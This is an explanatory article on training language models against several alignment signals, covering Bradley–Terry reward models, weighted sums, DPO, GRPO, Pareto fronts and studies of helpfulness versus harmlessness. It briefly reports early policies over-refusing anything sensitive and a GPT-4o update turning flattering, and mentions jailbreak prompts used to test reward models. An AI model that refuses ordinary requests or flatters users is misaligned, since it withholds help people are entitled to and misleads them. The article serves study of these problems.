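# Conflicting objectives in reward modelling: how training on several alignment signals changes a model's behaviour on each

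## What does it mean to train a model on several alignment signals?

Developers build a chat assistant by first training a large language model to predict text, then adjusting it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. This adjustment relies on judgements of how good the answers are, and a developer may want answers that are helpful, harmless, honest, warm and short. A quality that people or programs judge separately is called an alignment dimension. A reward signal is whatever supplies scores for a dimension during training, such as a model that imitates human judges, a fixed rule about length, a program that checks a calculation or the thumbs-up button in an app. The signals often agree, but sometimes they give the highest scores to different answers to the same request. Because training produces a single model, its behaviour on one dimension may then get worse as another improves.

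The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence. Developers also train the model to imitate good examples and reward it for correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

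### One request and two answers

Suppose a user with a toothache can't see a dentist until Monday and asks how much ibuprofen and paracetamol they can take together. The model could give a full dosing schedule, or it could decline to discuss doses and tell the user to ask a pharmacist. The dosing schedule is more helpful but also riskier, since the user may have a stomach ulcer or kidney condition they haven't mentioned.

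Suppose the dosing answer scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, and the referral answer scores 0.5 and 1.5. These numbers are invented, and only the gaps between them matter. The slides for *Safe RLHF*, a training method that keeps these two dimensions separate, include a starker case in which a user asks for help in becoming a serial killer. The refusal is labelled "Safe but Helpless" and the compliant answer "Unsafe but Helpful". Few people would hesitate to choose the refusal there, but the toothache case is more typical of the difficulty because a sensible person could defend either answer.

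### From comparisons to scores

Scores like these usually come from comparisons. Trainers show a person two responses to one prompt and ask which is better, because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Each comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l.

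To turn choices into numbers, most trainers assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden score r and makes the chance of preferring one to another depend only on the gap:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra layer, that outputs such a score for any prompt and response. Trainers fit it by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. In the toothache example, the helpfulness gap of 1.5 means that about 82% of judges would call the dosing answer more helpful, and the harmlessness gap of 2.0 means that about 88% would call the referral answer safer. The size of a gap therefore measures how predictable the judges' choice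 is, not how much harm is at stake, and this distinction matters when the scores are added together.

### Several scores, one number

With M dimensions the reward for a response is a vector, r = (r1, ..., rM). For the dosing answer it is (2.0, −0.5). Vectors have no natural order from best to worst, and so Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe how algorithms in that field often assume a utility function, a rule that maps the vector to one number. The simplest is a weighted sum:

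s = w1 r1 + ... + wM rM.

Combining several scores into one, by a weighted sum or any other method, is called scalarisation. A weighted sum is easy to implement but can fail to capture the trade-off people want. With weights of 0.5 each, the dosing answer gets 0.75 and the referral answer gets 1.0, so the referral wins. With 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the totals are 1.25 and 0.80, so the dosing answer wins. The result changes when the weight on helpfulness passes about 0.57. The developer cannot determine from the comparisons alone which side of that threshold to choose.

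The two answers form a conflicting pair, meaning two responses to one prompt whose reward differences have opposite signs on at least two dimensions (here +1.5 and −2.0). In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted such pairs while training three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60% of those their method picked for labelling on a dataset with two dimensions, 29 to 44% on one with four and 58 to 80% on one with five. Reward models, not people, supplied the labels. Conflict of this kind is still clearly common, though these shares are probably higher than a random sample would give. The method looks for labels that contradict the model's current preference, and whichever answer the model prefers, a conflicting pair has a label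 that contradicts that preference on at least one dimension.

### From scores to behaviour

The model in training is the policy, written π(y | x): the probability it gives to each possible response y to a prompt x. Trainers want a policy whose responses score highly on average, but they do not let it chase the score without limit, because a reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from. They therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage. The policy is to maximise

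average of s(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(s/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal weights, as before, the referral answer leads by 0.25. If the reference policy produced the two answers equally often, the dosing answer gets 44% of their combined probability at β = 1 but only about 8% at β = 0.1, so a small lead in the combined score can greatly change what users see.

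Trainers can't list every possible response, so they approximate the solution by sampling. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in that work), scores them, and converts each score into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

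Suppose the policy samples two more answers to the toothache question. A combined answer gives the limits printed on the packets, lists the conditions that rule out ibuprofen and describes the symptoms that need urgent care. A vague answer talks about dental hygiene. With equal weights, this group of four answers scores as follows.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Advantage |
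|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.68 |
| Referral | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | +0.08 |
| Combined | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.50 | +1.60 |
| Vague | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | −0.99 |

Although the dosing answer has the highest helpfulness score of the four, GRPO makes it less likely and makes the much less helpful referral answer slightly more likely.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above so that the reward appears as β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

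−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

DPO learns from labels that mark one response in a pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the policy has the order badly wrong. A conflicting pair has two contradictory labels, so the trainer must either merge them into one label or, as Vu and colleagues do, compute a loss for each dimension and combine the resulting updates.

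### The Pareto front

Some policies are worse than others no matter how the dimensions are weighted. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines one policy as Pareto-dominating another if its average score is at least as high on every dimension and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the scores of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front.

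Suppose four policies each always give a different one of the four toothache answers. The referral policy, at (0.5, 1.5), dominates the vague policy, at (0.3, 1.0), so the vague policy is off the front. The other three are on the front because switching from any one of them to another raises the score on one dimension and lowers it on the other. A fifth policy that tosses a coin between the dosing and referral answers averages (1.25, 0.5), which is lower on both dimensions than the combined policy's (1.8, 1.2).

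So the front depends on what the policy can write. Without the combined answer, a developer would see a steep tradeoff between helpfulness and safety. With it, moving from the dosing policy to the combined one lowers helpfulness by 0.2 and raises harmlessness by 1.7. A conflicting pair shows a conflict between two particular responses, which is much weaker than showing that the two goals conflict.

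### Three things that go by the name of conflict

In this literature, "conflict" can mean that two signals rank responses in opposite orders, that their gradients point in opposing directions, or that raters disagree. Each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Opposed rankings are the conflicting pairs already defined. They are a property of responses and scores, and exist before any training takes place.

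A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise a loss fastest, and training steps the other way. Two losses have opposed gradients when a step that lowers one tends to raise the other. On a single pair under DPO, two labels give opposed gradients exactly when they rank the answers differently. Let m be the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, with the dosing answer in first place, and let q = σ(m) be the policy's current preference for that answer. Vu and colleagues write the gradient as (q − Y)∇m, where Y is 1 if the label favours the dosing answer and 0 if it does not. The helpfulness label then contributes (q − 1)∇m and the harmlessness label q∇m, which point in opposite directions. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so q = 0.5, and with equal weights the two contributions cancel and the pair does not change the policy. With weights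 of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, they cancel at q = 0.7.

Gradients can also conflict when both dimensions agree on every pair in the data. Every prompt uses the same parameters, so comparisons that teach a model to refuse requests about weapons may also make it more likely to refuse the person with toothache. Conversely, the gradients of two losses may agree on average over a large batch that contains many conflicting pairs.

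Raters can disagree within a single dimension. Asked only which answer is more helpful, one rater picks the answer that gives doses, while another picks the one that refers the user to a pharmacist, because they think a pharmacist will get the user better treatment. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this split gives the two answers nearly equal scores. Because only one objective is involved, reweighting helpfulness against harmlessness will not resolve the disagreement.

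### Where the problem was first measured

The standard early study is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, which collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The first round gave 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds with better models added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for red-teaming. Most of the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters. Anthropic released the data as HH-RLHF, and researchers have often used it in experiments since.

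Bai and colleagues then trained reward models, which they called preference models, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of each kind from none to all in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on one kind alone did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time, so a score well below that means that whatever marks a response as helpful in one dataset tends to mark it as harmful in the other. This evidence is indirect because each pair had a label for only one quality, so nobody could count how many pairs the two qualities ranked in opposite orders.

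Mixing the data largely solved the problem in the reward models, and it worked better in larger ones. When the researchers multiplied the weight on the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They suggested that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones and can then apply a different standard to each. Adding a goal did not always cause a conflict, since large reward models trained on a mixture of these comparisons and judgements of summaries did equally well on both.

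The tension also appeared in the policies. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, repeats the finding that adding harmlessness data made the model significantly more harmless. But earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues scored a 52-billion-parameter policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Its harmlessness scores had risen to the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores remained within the ordinary range. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, probably did little to restrain the policy.

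The researchers thought this happened partly because refusal is easy to learn, since it takes little more than recognising a harmful request, whereas helping takes skill. They also pointed to the data. The red-teaming workers had always picked the worse response, so there were many examples of what to avoid and almost none of a good reply to a bad request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers partly corrected the balance by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

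## Why does a single reward score hide changes on each dimension?

Bai and colleagues scored their policy separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, so they could see that it had gained far more on harmlessness. One overall score would have shown only a gain. Information about the separate dimensions can disappear when trainers add scores together, evaluators average results over many prompts, or raters give a single verdict on a pair of answers. Trainers who kept the separate scores can go back to them after taking a sum or an average, but a single verdict is harder to break down because often nobody recorded the judgements behind it.

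### Adding the scores

Suppose a policy's answers score 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and after further training they score 1 and 3. If the trainer adds the scores, the total is 4 both times, so the training reward stays flat while the model becomes less helpful and more harmless. GRPO, which uses only the total, would give both kinds of answer the same advantage.

Unequal weights only change which trade-offs between dimensions leave the total score unchanged. In the toothache example, the dosing and referral answers both score 0.93 when helpfulness has a weight of about 0.57. At that weight, a policy could switch every user from one answer to the other without changing its average reward. With M dimensions, M − 1 of them can vary freely while the total stays fixed, so five scores can change in four independent directions without changing their sum.

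The reward doesn't favour such a switch. In the exact solution to the training problem, two answers with equal total scores keep the same relative probabilities as under the reference policy. But only the KL penalty discourages the switch, and trainers often set that penalty very low. A rising total can also hide a loss on one dimension. Moving from (3, 1) to (5, 0) raises the sum by 1 but lowers the harmlessness score from 1 to 0.

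### Averaging the results

Benchmark scores can also hide these changes, because they are usually averages over prompts. For example, suppose a test has 90 ordinary requests and 10 sensitive ones. If one version of a model handles 72 of the ordinary requests and 9 of the sensitive ones well, and the next version handles 76 and 5, both score 81 out of 100, although the second fails on half of the sensitive requests. In one training experiment, an average rose by 0.8 points while one of its two parts fell by 16.7 and the other rose by 18.3.

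Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately helps, but each score is still an average. A model's helpfulness score could stay the same while the model became less helpful on medical questions and more helpful on programming. The risk became public in 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o more flattering even though most of the company's tests had looked good.

In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary evaluation is least informative where values conflict. Their example is a cybersecurity expert who asks for code that looks for vulnerabilities. A test that scores one reply for helpfulness and safety may mark down both a refusal and unsafe code, but it doesn't measure whether the model noticed the conflict, asked if the expert had authorisation, or supplied the part that was safe to give. The researchers wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting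 goals, disagreement between legitimate stakeholders or missing information, and collected 364 responses from four models. By their criteria, only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% if partial successes count.

They present the pilot as a demonstration on synthetic prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often deployed models fail. They also didn't follow any model through training. The pilot supports the claim that ordinary scores leave something out, but it doesn't show that an average concealed a decline.

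### One label for two criteria

Now suppose that 100 people compare two replies to a borderline request, one that complies and one that refuses. Sixty of them judge only helpfulness, and all sixty prefer compliance. The other forty judge only harmlessness, and all forty prefer refusal. The trainer receives 60 votes against 40, with no note of who used which criterion. A Bradley–Terry model fits the score gap for which σ equals 0.6:

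ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

Each group is unanimous on its own criterion, but the combined result looks like a mild preference. A hundred people who each weighed both qualities and found the choice close could produce the same split, and so the same gap. If the trainer had fitted a separate reward model to each group, the two gaps would have grown in opposite directions without limit, because the Bradley–Terry loss on a unanimous vote keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, something else, such as a penalty on large scores, would have stopped them.

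A small gap can still produce a large change in behaviour, because a weak KL penalty magnifies it, as it did with the toothache answers. If the reference policy complies half the time, the trained policy complies 98% of the time at β = 0.1. With the same request and replies, but with forty raters judging helpfulness and sixty judging harmlessness, it would comply 2% of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

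Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's criterion is one case, and others are the rater's identity, facts that only the rater knows, and plain human inconsistency. Any reward model trained on such data has to merge the hidden contexts somehow. The researchers proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training merges them by the Borda count, an old voting rule. For a response a in a set A of possible responses,

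BC(a) = (1 / |A|) × the sum over all b in A of P(a preferred to b),

where a response ties with itself and gets one half for that comparison. The theorem states that the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

The proof starts from the point where the training loss is lowest. There, leaving aside any penalty on large scores, the wins that the model predicts for a response, summed over all its rivals, must equal the wins it actually received:

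Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c).

A response with more total wins must therefore get a higher score. The equation constrains only the total, so the model can be wrong about particular pairs.

Suppose 60% of raters judge only helpfulness and 40% judge only harmlessness, and they compare the dosing, combined and vague toothache answers using the scores given earlier. The helpfulness raters rank the dosing answer first, then the combined one, then the vague one, while the harmlessness raters rank the combined answer first, then the vague one, then the dosing one.

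| Answer | Preferred to dosing | Preferred to combined | Preferred to vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | tie | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Combined | 40% | tie | 100% | 0.63 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | tie | 0.30 |

If the comparisons include only the dosing and combined answers, the dosing answer leads by 0.405. Adding the vague answer puts the combined answer ahead by about 0.30. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of raters prefer the combined answer to the dosing answer, when only 40% do. The order changed because the comparisons included a poor third answer that every rater placed below the combined one, though many people would welcome the result.

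The dosing answer in this example beats every other option head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the known weaknesses that reward modelling inherits from the Borda count. Raters also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the helpfulness raters pretended to prefer the vague answer to the combined one, the combined answer's count would fall to 0.43 and the dosing answer would come first.

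A single reward score learned from comparisons also omits how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the minority of advice they badly need. Fitting the comparisons more accurately can't solve this in general. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everybody, while a second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. The second is better by 1 on average. If its values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse by 1. The votes split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can distinguish them.

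If hidden context disturbs the value of every response independently and in the same way, as ordinary noise might, the Borda ranking generally agrees with the ranking by average value. Helpfulness and harmlessness are unlikely to meet that condition, because they diverge sharply on some answers and hardly at all on others. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can take any value, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. In practice, the compared responses come from particular models, which change as the data comes in. The Borda count is therefore a guide to how merged labels behave, but it can't predict the exact scores of a real reward model.

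### What merged labels did to real reward models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B, an open model, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. Each reward model then scored 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response got the higher score. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a reward model agreed with human raters on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

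| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

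The standard model trained on both sets kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but it scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. The score alone doesn't show which responses those are.

The last four rows come from distributional reward models, the remedy named in the paper's title. These models output a spread of possible scores for each response, either as a mean and a variance or, in the categorical model, as probabilities over ten fixed values. A wide spread suggests that the labels behind the score conflicted. In one pair, where the prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the harmful answer had the higher mean but also the higher variance. Ranking responses pessimistically, by the 1st percentile of their possible scores, put the safe answer first. For the categorical model, this method cut the jailbreak rate from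 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of helpfulness accuracy.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores the text could explain. With the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The method can thus detect that a criterion is missing from the data, but not which one.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, the researchers trained no policy, so the jailbreak rates describe what a reward model would favour, not what an assistant would write. Second, they changed the labels to make the hidden context harder to infer. Most of the harmlessness prompts came from red-teaming, so with the original labels a reward model could usually infer from the prompt which criterion applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.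 When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original human rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time. The 25.1% figure comes from this relabelled dataset, in which the prompt no longer revealed the criterion. On the original data, a single score could follow one standard for hostile requests and another for innocent ones, as defenders of scalar rewards would expect.

### Is a scalar reward enough?

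In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from an agent maximising reward in its environment. They thought a reward consisting of one number (a scalar) could handle conflicting goals, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives" as well as different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and preferred a general method that covered those cases too.

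Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector methods, not scalar ones, are the more general. A single reward is a vector with one entry, so a vector method covers the scalar case, but a scalar method does not cover the vector case. They also object that weighted sums can rule out balanced answers. Suppose three answers score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). No answer dominates another, but no choice of weights puts the balanced answer first, because the weight on the first dimension would have to be below 0.375 to beat (4, 0) and above 0.625 to beat (0, 4). Weighted sums also cannot express some priorities, such as a strict rule that harmlessness comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties.

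These objections hold against weighted sums, but a scalar reward can combine the dimensions in other ways. Scoring each answer by its lower dimension gives 0, 0 and 1.5, so the balanced answer wins. If the scores can take only finitely many values, a weighted sum with a large enough weight on harmlessness also reproduces the strict priority. The first objection is weaker still for a policy's average scores, because a policy that picks (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability averages (2, 2), which beats the balanced answer on both dimensions. Each user of that policy still receives one of the extreme answers, so a developer who cares about individual replies has reason to prefer the nonlinear score.

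A single reward score is most defensible when it can also depend on the situation. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. One policy applies fixed weights to the stakes on each side. However strict the rule, a valuable enough task eventually outweighs it, even in situations where people never reward breaking the rule. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, the policy with the best-fitting fixed weights broke a rule with conduct stakes of 2.5 more than half the time once the task stakes passed 3.4.

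A second policy counts how often each action has earned a reward in each situation and chooses actions in about those proportions. After 20,000 rounds, its shortfall from the best possible behaviour, in the model's measure of long-run growth, was about a fifteenth of the fixed-weight policy's. The policy kept the two objectives separate, but Brennan and colleagues show that its advantage did not come from this, because a single score per action, equal to the logarithm of that action's count plus a small starting value, produces the same behaviour. The advantage came from letting the balance between the objectives differ between situations and change with experience. Their learner is idealised, and they don't claim that language models work this way, but the result shows that a single score does not have to fix the exchange rate between objectives.

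A reward model can already weigh objectives differently in different contexts, because the prompt is part of its input. It can rank compliance above refusal for the person with toothache and refusal above compliance for a would-be poisoner. Vamplew and colleagues accepted that some brain regions may represent value in something like a common currency, but objected that the rate at which hunger, thirst and other drives convert into it changes with context. That is a good objection to fixed weights, but a score that takes the context as an input can accommodate it.

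Even a flexible scalar has limits, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly. Preferences over uncertain outcomes can be represented by an average score if and only if they satisfy four conditions from expected utility theory. They must be complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive. They must be continuous, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. They must also be independent, so that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. A fifth condition concerns rewards that arrive step by step, and it matters less when one score covers a whole response.

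A limit on average harm can violate independence. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose average harmlessness is at least 0. Always giving the dosing answer averages −0.5 on harmlessness, which is below the limit, so always giving the vague answer is better. But if both policies give the referral answer half the time, the preference reverses. The dosing mixture now meets the limit, averaging 1.25 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and is far more helpful than the vague mixture, which averages 0.4 and 1.25. No fixed scores for individual answers can reproduce this reversal, because adding the same referral score to both sides can't change which side is larger.

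Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their definition of a goal. A company that has promised to keep harmful replies below a certain rate may reasonably answer that the definition is too narrow. A single score is enough for a trade-off that a developer can settle one reply at a time, but not for a constraint like this one.

### What nobody can read off a single score

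Of the objections to scalar rewards, only the one about diagnosis still holds after all these replies. Any continuous rule that combines two scores into one must give some different pairs the same value, because no continuous function maps every point on a plane to a different point on a line. Even if a nonlinear, context-dependent reward always selects the right answer, its users may be unable to tell whether a 4 came from (3, 1) or (1, 3).

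Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward makes it harder to investigate why a system did something undesirable. If an agent has only one objective, the only available explanation is that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate objectives, an investigator can ask which trade-off the agent made and what it would have done under another. Bao and colleagues similarly conclude that a language model's scalar reward can't show whether the model stayed safe by giving up usefulness or became useful by breaking a firm rule.

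It is also hard in practice to get the scalar right beforehand. Vamplew and colleagues warn in their 2024 overview that a utility function fixed in advance to represent everyone may represent only average preferences. A developer who later suspects this has happened needs the separate scores to check.

A trainer can still optimise a single number if the scores that went into it are recorded. This is easy when separate reward models supply the scores. When raters give only overall labels, the trainer has to decide what else to record before rating begins. In the 60–40 vote, an extra field for each rater's criterion would have shown that the apparent mild preference was two opposite preferences, each unanimous among the raters who used the same criterion.

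## What happens to each dimension when targets are trained alone and together?

To test directly whether two dimensions compete, a researcher trains three policies from the same starting model, one on the first dimension, one on the second and one on both, then scores all three on both dimensions. The first two policies show how training on one dimension affects the other, and the third shows whether training on both keeps the gains from each. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on toxicity and emotional awareness in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

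### The ratings and the models

Each participant rated five responses on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical gender bias, and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings, each on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey defined toxic language as language that is rude, disrespectful or threatening, or that attacks a cultural, racial or gender group. It defined emotional awareness as correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account.

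All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile. The responses came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering. It was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy, so participants saw a wider range of behaviour than a commercial assistant would show. The model answered one angry question about a man who had killed a little girl by listing violent punishments for him. A rater could call that toxic and still find it attuned to the user's anger. Participants rated 20.8% of the responses they considered emotionally aware as toxic, and 33.5% as stereotypically biased.

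Ali and colleagues used only toxicity and emotional awareness as training targets. They trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, only one of them larger than 8 billion. All were "uncensored" versions, which lack the usual safety training. The researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' responses for toxicity, anywhere from 0 to 1, and marked emotional awareness as absent (0) or present (1). In a reassuring but small check of 50 responses, two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average.

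The effect of training on one model is its score after training minus its score before. The researchers pooled the seven effects θ1, ..., θ7 into a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ wi θi / Σ wi, where wi = 1 / (σi² + τ²).

Here σi² is the uncertainty in the effect on model i, and τ² is the estimated variance between models. A precisely measured effect gets more weight, but if the models differ a lot, τ² dominates and the weights become nearly equal.

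### Two targets, alone and together

With DPO, the three kinds of training had these pooled effects. Negative numbers are improvements for toxicity, and positive numbers are improvements for emotional awareness.

| Training target | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| Emotional awareness only | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
| Both | −0.159 | +0.084 |

(The −0.146 follows from the difference of 0.097 that Ali and colleagues report between the two single-target policies.)

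Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by about a quarter of the scale. The joint policy's reduction was about two thirds as large, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). Its emotional awareness was only 0.016 higher than the toxicity-only policy's, or fewer than two extra emotionally aware responses in a hundred, and none of the differences in emotional awareness was significant (all p > 0.13). On these results, a developer who cared about both qualities would have done best to train on toxicity alone.

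The joint policy's toxicity result was also not detectably different from that of the policy trained only on emotional awareness (a difference of 0.013, p = 0.743). Adding labels that directly compared responses for toxicity had no detectable effect on toxicity, which is surprising and needs an explanation.

Training on either target alone also improved the other dimension. Training on emotional awareness achieved 60% of the toxicity reduction that toxicity labels did, and training on toxicity achieved about 80% of the gain in emotional awareness that emotional awareness labels did. This is probably because toxic responses seldom show much consideration for the user's feelings, so the response that rates better on one dimension usually rates better on the other. Even so, the joint target performed worse than expected.

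Ali and colleagues compared finished policies with the starting models, so their results can't show whether toxicity fell further during joint training and then rose again.

### Dilution or conflict?

According to the supplement, the researchers trained the joint policy by pooling every preference pair from both dimensions and applying the ordinary DPO loss to the whole set. They didn't halve the data for each target, which rules out the most obvious way that a lack of toxicity data could explain the joint policy's result.

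But a pair's influence on the policy also depends on the length of training. Suppose each dimension supplies 1,000 pairs. A joint run that makes one pass through the pooled set uses all 1,000 toxicity pairs, as the toxicity-only run did, and takes twice as many steps. If the joint run has the same number of steps as the toxicity-only run, it uses only about 500 toxicity pairs. Ali and colleagues don't report the number of pairs or steps in each run, so either could have happened.

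If the joint run used every toxicity pair as often as the toxicity-only run did, dilution is a poor explanation. The joint policy would have had all of the toxicity training, plus emotional-awareness training that lowers toxicity by itself. A smaller reduction in toxicity would then suggest that the two sets of labels interfered with each other, or that something went wrong during the longer joint run.

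If the number of steps was fixed, a rough guess is that the joint effect would fall halfway between the two single-target effects:

(−0.243 − 0.146) / 2 = −0.195.

The observed −0.159 differs from this by 0.036. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about the same size, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and dilution alone could explain the result.

Some real conflict is likely in either case. When the more emotionally aware response in a pair was also the more toxic, the two labels would cancel at the start of training, as they did for the toothache answers. When the two dimensions agreed, the pair would count twice. A further run could distinguish between the explanations by mixing the toxicity pairs with an equal number of pairs irrelevant to both qualities. If the resulting policy also lost a third of its toxicity reduction, the emotional-awareness labels would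 not be the cause. None of the study's four experiments includes such a run.

Joint training can avoid simple dilution by fixing how much each dimension counts. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one language model a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each preference pair trains the head for its own objective, along with the layers that all the heads share. The loss first averages over the pairs for each objective, giving L1, ..., LH, and then combines the averages with chosen weights:

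L = α1 L1 + ... + αH LH.

In a pooled dataset, a dimension with twice as many pairs has twice the influence. In Shen and colleagues' method, its influence depends on α instead. Contradictory labels also train different heads, though they still affect the same shared layers. Shen and colleagues report that several objectives improved at once, with limited interference, in mathematics, human values and tutoring. Their method differs from pooled DPO in several ways, so its success doesn't show what went wrong for the joint policy in the toxicity experiment.

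### DPO against GRPO

Ali and colleagues also trained on both dimensions with GRPO, which lowered toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. DPO's effect was about eight times as large on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. They conclude that DPO is the better method for training on several values.

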